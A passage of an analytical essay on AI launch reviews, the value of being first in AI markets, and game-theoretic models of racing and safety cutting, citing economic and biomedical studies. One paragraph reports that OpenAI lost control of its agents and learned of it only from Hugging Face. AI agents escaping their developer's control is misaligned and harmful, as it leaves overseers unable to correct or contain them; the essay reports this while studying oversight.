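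No such treaty exists, so the objection is strong against a long slowdown in research by one country, but it is much weaker against a required review that takes a few weeks. A country can also make foreign companies follow its rules when they sell there, as the EU does. These rules are harder to enforce when a model's weights have been published, because the Commission can order a foreign developer to withdraw the model from the European market but can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

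### Checking that companies comply

Inspectors can verify a launch review fairly easily. The launch date is public, the company can hand over its test records, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. A limit on the pace of research is harder to check, because the work happens in private and the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and needs to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

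Good records don't help if the company doesn't know what its models are doing. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. An inspector who relied on OpenAI's reports would not have found out any sooner. This is a reason to give outside auditors direct access to a company's systems. The White House Accord's third layer could include such access but doesn't guarantee it.

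Inspectors don't have to catch every violation, though, if the penalty is large enough. Skipping the review in the four-week example gained the company $75m. Suppose its worldwide revenue is $30bn, so that the maximum European fine is $900m. With a one in ten chance of paying that maximum, the expected fine is $90m, which is more than the company gained. At $1m per violation, California would have to prove more than 75 separate violations to outweigh the gain, even if it were certain to catch them all.

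## How much being first is worth in AI

The result of the four-week example depended almost entirely on the $80m that the company lost by waiting. Business researchers have tested since the 1970s whether the first company to enter a market keeps it, and found that this happens much less reliably than people who want to launch early tend to assume. The real loss from waiting may therefore be smaller than those people expect. However, the research was mostly on products such as nappies and photocopiers. The AI market is younger and moves faster, and its customers are loyal only in some ways.

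### Why coming first can pay, and why it often doesn't

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, gave the subject its standard framework. They reviewed the existing research and described three ways in which early entry can produce a lasting advantage:

- A technological lead. The pioneer improves with practice and can protect what it learns through patents or secrecy.
- Control of scarce inputs. It can take the best sites, suppliers or distribution channels before anyone else wants them.
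- Switching costs. Customers who have trained their staff on one product, or built other things around it, need a strong reason to leave.

*First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter by the same authors, includes a fourth, network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

An early AI launch is more likely to help a company by creating switching costs than by securing scarce resources or building network effects. A business that has built its software around one model may not want to redo that work for another. Companies secure scarce chips and electricity through large long-term contracts, so launching in March instead of April makes little difference. Network effects look weak for a chatbot, since one person's answers don't get much better when a neighbour signs up.

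Lieberman and Montgomery also listed four advantages of coming later. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's research and its work teaching customers what the product is for. They can wait to see which technology works and what people want. A change in technology may let them enter the market, and the pioneer may respond slowly because it doesn't want to undercut a product that still sells. The economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent, and had duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. AI companies can move faster than that, partly because they can train their models on the answers of a rival's released model.

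### What happened to the pioneers

In early studies, pioneers had an average market share of about 30%. Most of these studies relied on two databases that covered only surviving businesses. In one database, 52% of firms said, when asked, that they had been "one of the pioneers" in their market.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, relied on accounts written when each market was new. They studied 50 product categories, using 450 articles and 125 books, and identified the first firm to sell in 36 of them. This method catches mistakes that a survey would miss. For example, a magazine in 1967 called Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, a "pioneer in restaurant franchising". Golder and Tellis then compared the pioneers with "early leaders", the firms that sold the most when each market began to grow quickly.

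| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

Counting failed pioneers explains about half of the fall from 30% to 10%. The surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%, but 47% of all pioneers had a share of zero, which brings the average down to 10%. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to having identified the real pioneers. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after them in markets that began after the Second World War. Pampers, for instance, arrived 11 years after a disposable nappy called Chux.

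The table makes following look safer than it is. A firm counts as an early leader only if it was already winning, so the 8% failure rate excludes followers that never became leaders. The results also depend on how a market is defined. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant to copying, while Lieberman and Montgomery consider it the pioneer of plain-paper copying. But the main finding holds even in a test designed to favour pioneers. In seven categories that Golder and Tellis chose because they had a famous pioneer, 29% of the pioneers failed.

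William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Whether an AI company could expect a similar advantage depends on how fast its market changes, the central factor in Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla's 2005 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, they found that pioneers were more likely to thrive when the market evolved slowly and the technology didn't change much. Suarez and Lanzolla developed the argument further in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* (2007). The mechanisms that protect a pioneer need time to work, and a new generation of technology can make the pioneer's experience and equipment much less valuable.

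A later study of European mobile phone companies, which Lanzolla co-wrote, supports this. The pioneers of second-generation networks had advantages in market share and profit, but lost them when the third generation arrived. Franco and colleagues (2009) found that pioneers with poor technology survived less often than firms that responded later or stayed out of the new generation.

### How long the top place lasts

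By Suarez and Lanzolla's reasoning, AI should be a bad market for pioneers, and model rankings are mostly consistent with that. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared models on an index of eight benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for roughly a year. From about April 2024, the lead changed more often and by smaller margins.

In November 2026, Anthropic's lead in AI capabilities lasted about a week. Its Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The previous record was 169. On November 17, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

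The record score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead represents about four months of progress. OpenAI made up that ground in eight days because it already had a model nearly ready, even though it had held back some of its work that summer. When several companies train models on similar schedules, the ranking in any week partly reflects who released last. If Anthropic had spent four more weeks on review, it would have lost its eight days at the top and then spent about three weeks selling an older model against GPT-6.2 Astra. It would have lost some sales, but it would then have launched a model about as good as its rival's.

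The models customers use also change quickly. Demirer and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models from different companies. The ten most popular models there in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point that year. Most customers weren't using the best model, either. About nine-tenths of the text went through models that scored 0.6 or less on the study's index, when the best available scored above 0.7. Leading a benchmark for a week may therefore bring a company more publicity than business.

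### Whether customers stay

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied the release of three new models on OpenRouter in early 2025. Use of each jumped, then levelled off within a few weeks. The new users mostly didn't come from competitors. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, while use of rival models showed no obvious change. Two new Google models grew quickly without visibly taking users from other models.

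Customers also accept higher prices and lower test scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens, the fragments of text that companies bill by, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Claude scored 60.4% on a coding test on which Gemini scored 72.9%, and developers still used Claude more. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, which at first limited how much developers could use Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* similarly found that cheaper Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

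MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes a workshop where this loyalty surprised the economists, because changing models on OpenRouter is very easy. They suggested that testing a replacement may be expensive, that customers may have built their applications around one model, or that models may be good at different things. On Microsoft's cloud service, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but Demirer and colleagues found that most of those firms still sent over 90% of their use to a single model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in April 2026.

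Switching costs make customers worth winning early, because they tend to stay. They also make a company's existing customers unlikely to leave over a four-week delay.

*State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, contains the best evidence for hurrying. It groups users by the month they started using a model and tracks how many return. Most groups shrink quickly, with a few exceptions. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month, far more than in later groups. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, only the group from the launch month stayed. The study's explanation is that customers build the first model that solves their problem into their systems, so the problem is already solved when later models arrive. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models whose rapid growth Fradkin recorded, never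 had a group that stayed.

The explanation is plausible but unproven, since the earliest users of a product may just be the most enthusiastic. The dates also allow for more delay than the study suggests. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, about three months before its loyal users arrived. These users were also loyal to a model that could do something new, which an ordinary upgrade often can't.

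OpenAI started ahead among businesses but has lost its lead on one measure. Ramp, which handles companies' cards and bills, tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay. In January 2026, 35.9% paid OpenAI, 19.5% paid Anthropic and 4.5% paid Google, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that by April, Anthropic had reached 34.4% and OpenAI had fallen to 32.3%. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* puts Anthropic's share in mid-2023 at under 1%.

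The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that these figures count customers, not money, and are weighted heavily towards American companies. They may also understate Google's position, because Google includes Gemini in its office software. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* warns against calling Anthropic the definitive leader and mentions frequent outages. Many businesses had added Anthropic without dropping OpenAI. At the start of the year, 16% of businesses were paying both, twice the share a year earlier.

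We can't infer much from this about people who use a chatbot at home. They rarely compare models on a marketplace, and a familiar name, habit and years of saved conversations may make them less likely to switch than a business whose engineers have built software around a model. If ChatGPT's early start has lasting value, that value is probably greatest among these users.

### What a company can be first to do

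Being "first" in AI can mean creating a new kind of product, offering a new capability, or releasing an ordinary upgrade a few weeks before a rival.

Being first is potentially worth the most with a new kind of product. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, is the obvious example, although Meta had put a similar chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online for Americans that August. In Golder and Tellis's terms, ChatGPT looks more like an early leader than a pioneer, and early leaders often keep their position for years. A month's delay to a launch like that could be very expensive if a rival were about to offer the same thing. But such launches are rare, and they are the ones where the company knows least about how people will use the product. Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that very large companies should probably aim to follow quickly, while small start-ups may have no good option but to pioneer a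 market or a niche.

A new capability seems to be worth months of business, and sometimes longer. Claude became popular for programming, and *State of AI* reports that Anthropic received more than 60% of spending on programming through OpenRouter for most of the period it covers, first dropping below that share in the week of November 17, 2025. Claude's lead by volume was less secure, because xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 overtook it among programmers after its release in August. If a review delays a launch and a rival releases the capability first, the company could therefore lose some of its most loyal future customers. However, capability thresholds are meant to catch capabilities that no earlier model had, so these are bad launches to save time on.

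Most releases are upgrades, and most reviews put only a few weeks of an upgrade's sales at risk. The evidence suggests that waiting costs fairly little in these cases. Customers of the older model mostly stay with it until the new one arrives, and Anthropic has tended to charge about the same for both, so it would keep collecting much of the same revenue during a delay. It would mainly lose the extra use that a better model would have attracted.

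Suppose a four-week delay to an upgrade costs the company $10m instead of $80m, and everything else in the earlier example stays the same. With half the harm reversible, the review is worth $25m to society, so it is worthwhile even if none of the lost sales go to rivals. This matters because Fradkin's results cast doubt on the assumption that rivals would pick up 90% of those sales. If a new model mostly creates new uses, a delay costs society nearly as much as it costs the company. The company would still gain by skipping the review, but only $5m instead of $75m, so a modest fine or some pride in its work might be enough to stop it.

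### When AI speeds up AI research

All these findings come from markets in which people did most of the research. If AI does a growing share of it, the company with the best model can build the next one faster, and a small lead might grow until nobody can catch up. Being a month ahead would then be worth far more than a month of sales. Pachocki's reason for steering OpenAI's research towards self-improving AI relies on a similar argument.

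Faster progress doesn't by itself give the leading company more time ahead of its rivals. Suppose two companies follow the same path, with one a month behind. The gap in their capabilities is whatever the leader gained in the past month. If progress speeds up from 10 points a month to 40, that gap grows from 10 points to 40, but the follower still reaches each level one month after the leader. The bigger gap would matter if the leader could use that month to do something irreversible, such as disabling its rivals' computers.

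A lead grows only if something slows the follower down or gives the leader more resources, and early profits can give the leader more resources. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how Samsung repeatedly entered new generations of memory chips first, earned high profits while it had little competition, and spent them on reaching the next generation first. An AI company could spend its early profits on computing power in the same way. But a single launch review would take little from that budget. For a company with $30bn in yearly revenue, even the original four-week delay would cost about $80m, or roughly one day's revenue.

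So far, leads in the public rankings have shrunk from about a year to about a week while AI's part in research has grown. That counts against the argument that a lead compounds, but it doesn't refute it, because companies may have better models that they haven't released, and outsiders may not see a compounding lead in a ranking of products.

The argument has little to do with public launch dates. OpenAI's staff can already use a model before its final review, so a delay at that stage slows research only by reducing revenue or feedback from customers. The earlier review, before staff get access, could slow researchers directly.

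If a new model would make a company's research *s* times as fast, a review lasting *d* weeks sets the company back by *d* × (1 − 1/*s*) weeks. For a two-week review, the delay is about three days if the model makes research 25% faster, and about 11 days if it makes research five times as fast. However powerful the model is, the delay can't exceed the two weeks of the review, unless a rival uses that time to shut the company out. A model that kept research going at five times its old speed for months would also reach the Critical level in OpenAI's 2025 framework, where safeguards had to come first anyway.

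## Whether competition makes developers less careful

Even a modest reward for being first could start a race to the bottom. Researchers have modelled such races mathematically since at least 2013. Most of their models predict that competition makes developers less careful, partly because they assume that safety slows a company down and that winning is worth a lot. The models are therefore more useful for working out what makes the problem better or worse than for showing that it exists. There is much less evidence about how real people behave, and the best of it comes from outside AI.

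### A race in which safety costs speed

Later work usually starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so adding safety slows it by an equal amount. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The chance of disaster therefore depends only on the winner's safety level.

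A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

Take the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the trim gains it ε*se*/µ. But with *n* teams it already had a one in *n* chance of winning, and in that case the trim makes a disaster more likely by ε. That costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

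Safety level = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Chance of disaster = 1 − µ / (*e* × *n*), or zero if safety is complete

With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. Both would be better off at complete safety, because each would still have an even chance of winning. But neither would stay there, because cutting safety by a small amount ε would add 0.67ε to a team's expected payoff by improving its chance of winning, and subtract only 0.5ε by raising the risk of disaster.

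The danger grows when teams know more. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weaker teams cut safety more, and the winner chooses a safety level of half its capability. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 1, so its safety level averages 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can keep a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety further to win.

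The table applies the formulas with µ = 1.5 throughout.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level, up to 1 | Disaster: two teams, *e* = 1 | Disaster: five teams, *e* = 1 | Disaster: two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ / *en* | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Their own capability | *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | lead / *e* | 52% | 75% | 30% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. In the first row, this is because a team with a smaller chance of winning is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

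Reducing enmity between developers helps in every case. OpenAI tried to do this in 2018 when it promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it.

The model fits AI companies best in linking how careful a leader is to the size of its lead, since leads in the public rankings have shrunk to about a week. It fits less well in treating the race as a single contest that ends when somebody wins, because AI companies release one system after another, and coming second with any one of them seems to do a company fairly little harm.

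### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast companies choose to go. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. The race runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three companies' stakes.

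The three companies go too fast for two reasons. First, a company that speeds up endangers what all three have at stake but considers only the danger to its own stake. Second, speeding up improves its chance of winning a commercial prize only by reducing its rivals' chances, so nobody's chances change if all three speed up together.

Gan calculates how much safety a month of delay has to buy before a company will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole race. A common rule that maximises the companies' joint value accepts a month's delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. A racing company asks for more:

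Reduction required = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of companies, κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan uses *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The first part of the formula comes to 0.75% and the second to 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. A racing company therefore requires 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the common rule does.

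| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but the prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% in the first row are assumptions that Gan took from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability. Gan set κ at whatever level makes companies choose that half, so its value isn't a measurement either. The 69 months is a result that depends on all of these inputs.

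The results depend heavily on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of about 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario. The prize for speed also explains less of the difference, 44% on average instead of 65%. If the chance is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the race it starts from, because companies would go faster than Gan assumes even with no prize for speed. Someone who puts the chance at 5% can therefore accept the reasoning but can't use these numbers.

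### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan also considers a case in which one company slows to the common rule's pace while the other two choose their own. The other two also slow down, from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan emphasises that this reduction is only 27% of what a common rule would achieve. It is still large, and the result goes against the idea that rivals speed up when a careful company slows down.

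That response isn't guaranteed. If one of three companies holds back slightly, its rivals slow down when the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up when it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount.

Hardly any board would agree to be the careful company. Gan's formulas imply that it would finish about four years after the others and that its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%.

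A month-long review is a much smaller sacrifice, but the same formulas show why companies would still prefer to make it together. Leaving aside any gain in safety, a company that finishes a month late on its own loses about 2.7% of its expected payoff. If all three finish a month late, each loses only 0.25%, about one-eleventh as much, because their odds against one another stay the same. Both figures overstate the loss from an ordinary launch review, which usually delays sales while research continues.

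Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which has companies audit their safety controls but does not limit their speed. If audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing companies would respond by putting the remaining 75% into capability. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, whereas a common rule on speed with the same safety share would reduce it to 4%. When Gan makes safety research more productive instead, companies go faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

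The audits are still worth having in this model because they prevent more than a quarter of the danger. Arriving early wins a company just as much as before, so the audits don't slow the race. But Gan represents audits only as extra or better safety research. The model doesn't cover an auditor with the power to hold back an AI model, which would limit speed directly.

Gan's companies slow to the common pace in only one other case, when they all publish every capability finding immediately, so that nobody can get ahead. Gan accepts that real companies fall well short of this, because they publish late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

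### When rivals would rather slow down

In Gan's model, companies choose a pace once and keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

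What happens depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single hazard rate:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and no stable arrangement keeps them at the pace of safety knowledge.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, they may race or they may pace themselves, and either pattern is stable once it has started.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing isn't. A leading firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

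The two limits are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. If it advances at nine-tenths of their top speed, the limits drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make firms hold back. Money spent on safety research could therefore also make restraint more likely.

In the middle range, two firms in identical circumstances could end up racing or slowing to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too, so it races. Against a rival that would join it at a safe pace, the leader does better to slow down.

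Secrecy makes pacing harder. If outsiders see a firm's models only when it deploys them, the firm can race unobserved until then and build a lead that its rival can't undo. Fudenberg and Koh find that in part of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay before outsiders see the models is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm has less reason to speed up if it knows its rival will see this and respond. That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are safest when they know least. But their teams choose only once, so a team can use news about a rival only to adjust its own corner-cutting. AI companies are closer to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they compete again with every release. Even so, if a company learns from an evaluator's report only that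 a rival is close behind, it might hurry.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines trust, meaning a firm's belief that its rival is rational. When trust is low, every stable outcome ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the stable outcomes include both stopping immediately and racing to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

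In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because a disaster would end their own profits. That assumption is reasonable for an accident that would shut down the industry. It fits much less well when an AI model helps criminals defraud strangers, since both companies would stay in business. When the harm falls on outsiders, the firms themselves face little danger, and Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that they will race.

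### How much trust a careful company needs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what makes cooperation on safety stable. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They treat each company as choosing whether to cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, or to defect by letting it slip. Cooperation becomes more likely when:

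- companies trust each other to cooperate
- they gain a lot if everyone cooperates
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't
- a company gains little by defecting while the others cooperate
- everyone loses a lot if everyone defects

When none of the harm could be undone, the four-week review was worth $10m to the company. Waiting cost it $80m if rivals went ahead and $8m if they waited too. If *p* is the chance that rivals will wait, the company should do the review when $10m is more than $8m × *p* + $80m × (1 − *p*). That requires *p* to be above 97%, because the company gains $2m from the review if rivals wait and loses $70m if they don't. Almost no company could be that sure of its competitors.

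A company needs much less trust in its rivals to delay an ordinary upgrade, where waiting alone cost only $10m. If rivals would still take 90% of the lost sales, waiting together costs $1m. A review worth $5m to the company, as it was when half the harm could be undone, is then worthwhile if the company thinks its rivals are more than about 56% likely to wait. Companies can therefore cooperate far more easily when they would lose less by trusting a rival that doesn't wait, even if they trust each other no more than before.

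Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies don't generally race to the bottom on safety, despite gaining a great deal by reaching the market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They don't think self-regulation is hopeless, but note that the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's equivalent, the Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear body and impose meaningful penalties.

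They acknowledge that their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first. Where that advantage is weak, companies have less reason to race. Competition can even encourage care when customers can judge safety and will pay for it. A business that buys an AI model will soon notice if the model keeps deleting files, but it is much less likely to notice that the developer skipped a test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

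A company can also become less careful without deciding to. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, simulate what happens when testing falls behind capability. In the simulation, tests increasingly underestimate how dangerous models are, and developers discover late that a model has crossed a threshold. The work assumes that competition between companies is one cause of weak testing, so it doesn't provide evidence that competition has this effect.

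### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them in a simple race and told each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. For example, if one player chose Unsafe and the other chose Safe, the first earned 2.4 units and the second 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

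Players who chose Unsafe risked losing everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The risk was the share of rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

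People in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, about 64% of the time. The researchers added this group after seeing how the first two had behaved, and 69% of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions that accounted for nationality, age and the course of the race.

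In analyses the researchers hadn't planned, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next. This is the clearest pattern in the data, though it narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of regression they had registered in advance.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate was reversed, with players who were ahead choosing Unsafe more often. "Drives" is too strong a word for this, and the researchers caution that the regressions show associations and can't isolate causes.

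The game's rules explain some of the behaviour. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win. Even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, that one choice carried only a 10% risk, and the player could expect to earn about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and tying. A player who was far behind risked little by playing Unsafe, because losers couldn't suffer the setback. A struggling AI company's product, however, can do damage whether or not it wins the market.

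The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group who played alone, but it offers modest support for the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to the other. AI executives have much more than £2 at stake, including their reputations, and they have lawyers and months to think. Any of these differences could weaken or strengthen the effect. Players also saw their rival's choice after every round, whereas an AI company usually sees only that a rival has launched and has to guess how thorough the review was. It may therefore react to a shortcut that its rival never took.

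### Races to publish protein structures

The strongest evidence that competition itself lowers quality comes from biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the prestige. Researchers deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of each structure's quality. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records in *Race to the Bottom* (2025).

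Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. Structures that looked more important attracted more competing teams, and scientists solved them faster but less well.

Promising proteins might be harder to work on, which would explain the lower quality even without competition. Hill and Stein therefore looked separately at scientists in large structural genomics projects, whose jobs depend less on publishing first. Among these scientists, the link between a protein's promise and rushed, lower-quality work was weaker. This makes competition a much more convincing explanation, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

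These were professionals doing their real jobs, with their careers at stake, and they cut quality even though other experts could look up the measures of it. Outsiders have a much harder time judging the tests inside an AI company, so the temptation to cut quality there could be greater. If the most promising projects are also the most rushed, AI companies will hurry most over models with new abilities, which need the most careful review.

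The comparison is limited because a crude protein structure rarely hurts anyone, and another team can improve it later. Scientists might take more care if a mistake could kill people or bankrupt their employer. Lower quality in the archive is also different from a skipped safety check. The study supports the general claim that people rush when someone else may finish first, but we can't use it to estimate how many days an AI company would cut from a review.

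*Scooped!*, a companion study by Hill and Stein, examined how much teams lose when they come second in these races. Second-place teams still received about 45% of the two competing papers' combined citations. Structural biologists who were surveyed overestimated the loss. If AI executives make the same mistake, they could cut reviews to avoid a fairly small loss.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

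In an AI company, competition often means that reviewers face a launch date. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied how deadlines can affect reviews in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the FDA has had target dates for finishing its reviews. Carpenter and his colleagues found that approvals clustered in the weeks before those deadlines.

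They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a drug later left the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for those approved just before a deadline. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. But few drugs are withdrawn, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8.

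With so few cases, a handful of errors can change the result. FDA staff wrote to the journal that the data contained mistakes and that they found no statistically significant difference using corrected records. Carpenter's team made corrections and stood by its main finding. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

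Even a firm association wouldn't prove that haste caused the problems. Reviewers may settle the easy cases early and argue about the doubtful drugs until the deadline. The doubtful drugs might have caused more problems however long the review had lasted.

The FDA had no competitors, so these studies are about deadlines and don't directly test the effect of rivalry. They are relevant because an AI company's reviewers also face a deadline set by someone else. Those reviewers are in a weaker position than the FDA in one important way, because they work for the company whose product they are judging. A drug has usually been through years of trials before its final review, but an AI company can change a hosted model after release much more easily than a manufacturer can change a pill.

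An AI company could run the same comparison on its own records. It would check whether more faults turned up after release in models its reviewers approved in the last few days before an announced date than in models they approved earlier. With only a few dozen launches to compare, it would have the same small-sample problem as Carpenter's team.

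## Releases in which review was shortened or overruled

AI companies don't publish the records needed for such a comparison. Outsiders learn about hurried reviews mainly from journalists and lawsuits, and occasionally from a company that explains its own mistake. In most known cases, the company shortened a review or went ahead despite a warning. The clearest example of a skipped review is a 2022 test in India, which seems to have done little harm.

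### Microsoft and Google in 2022 and 2023

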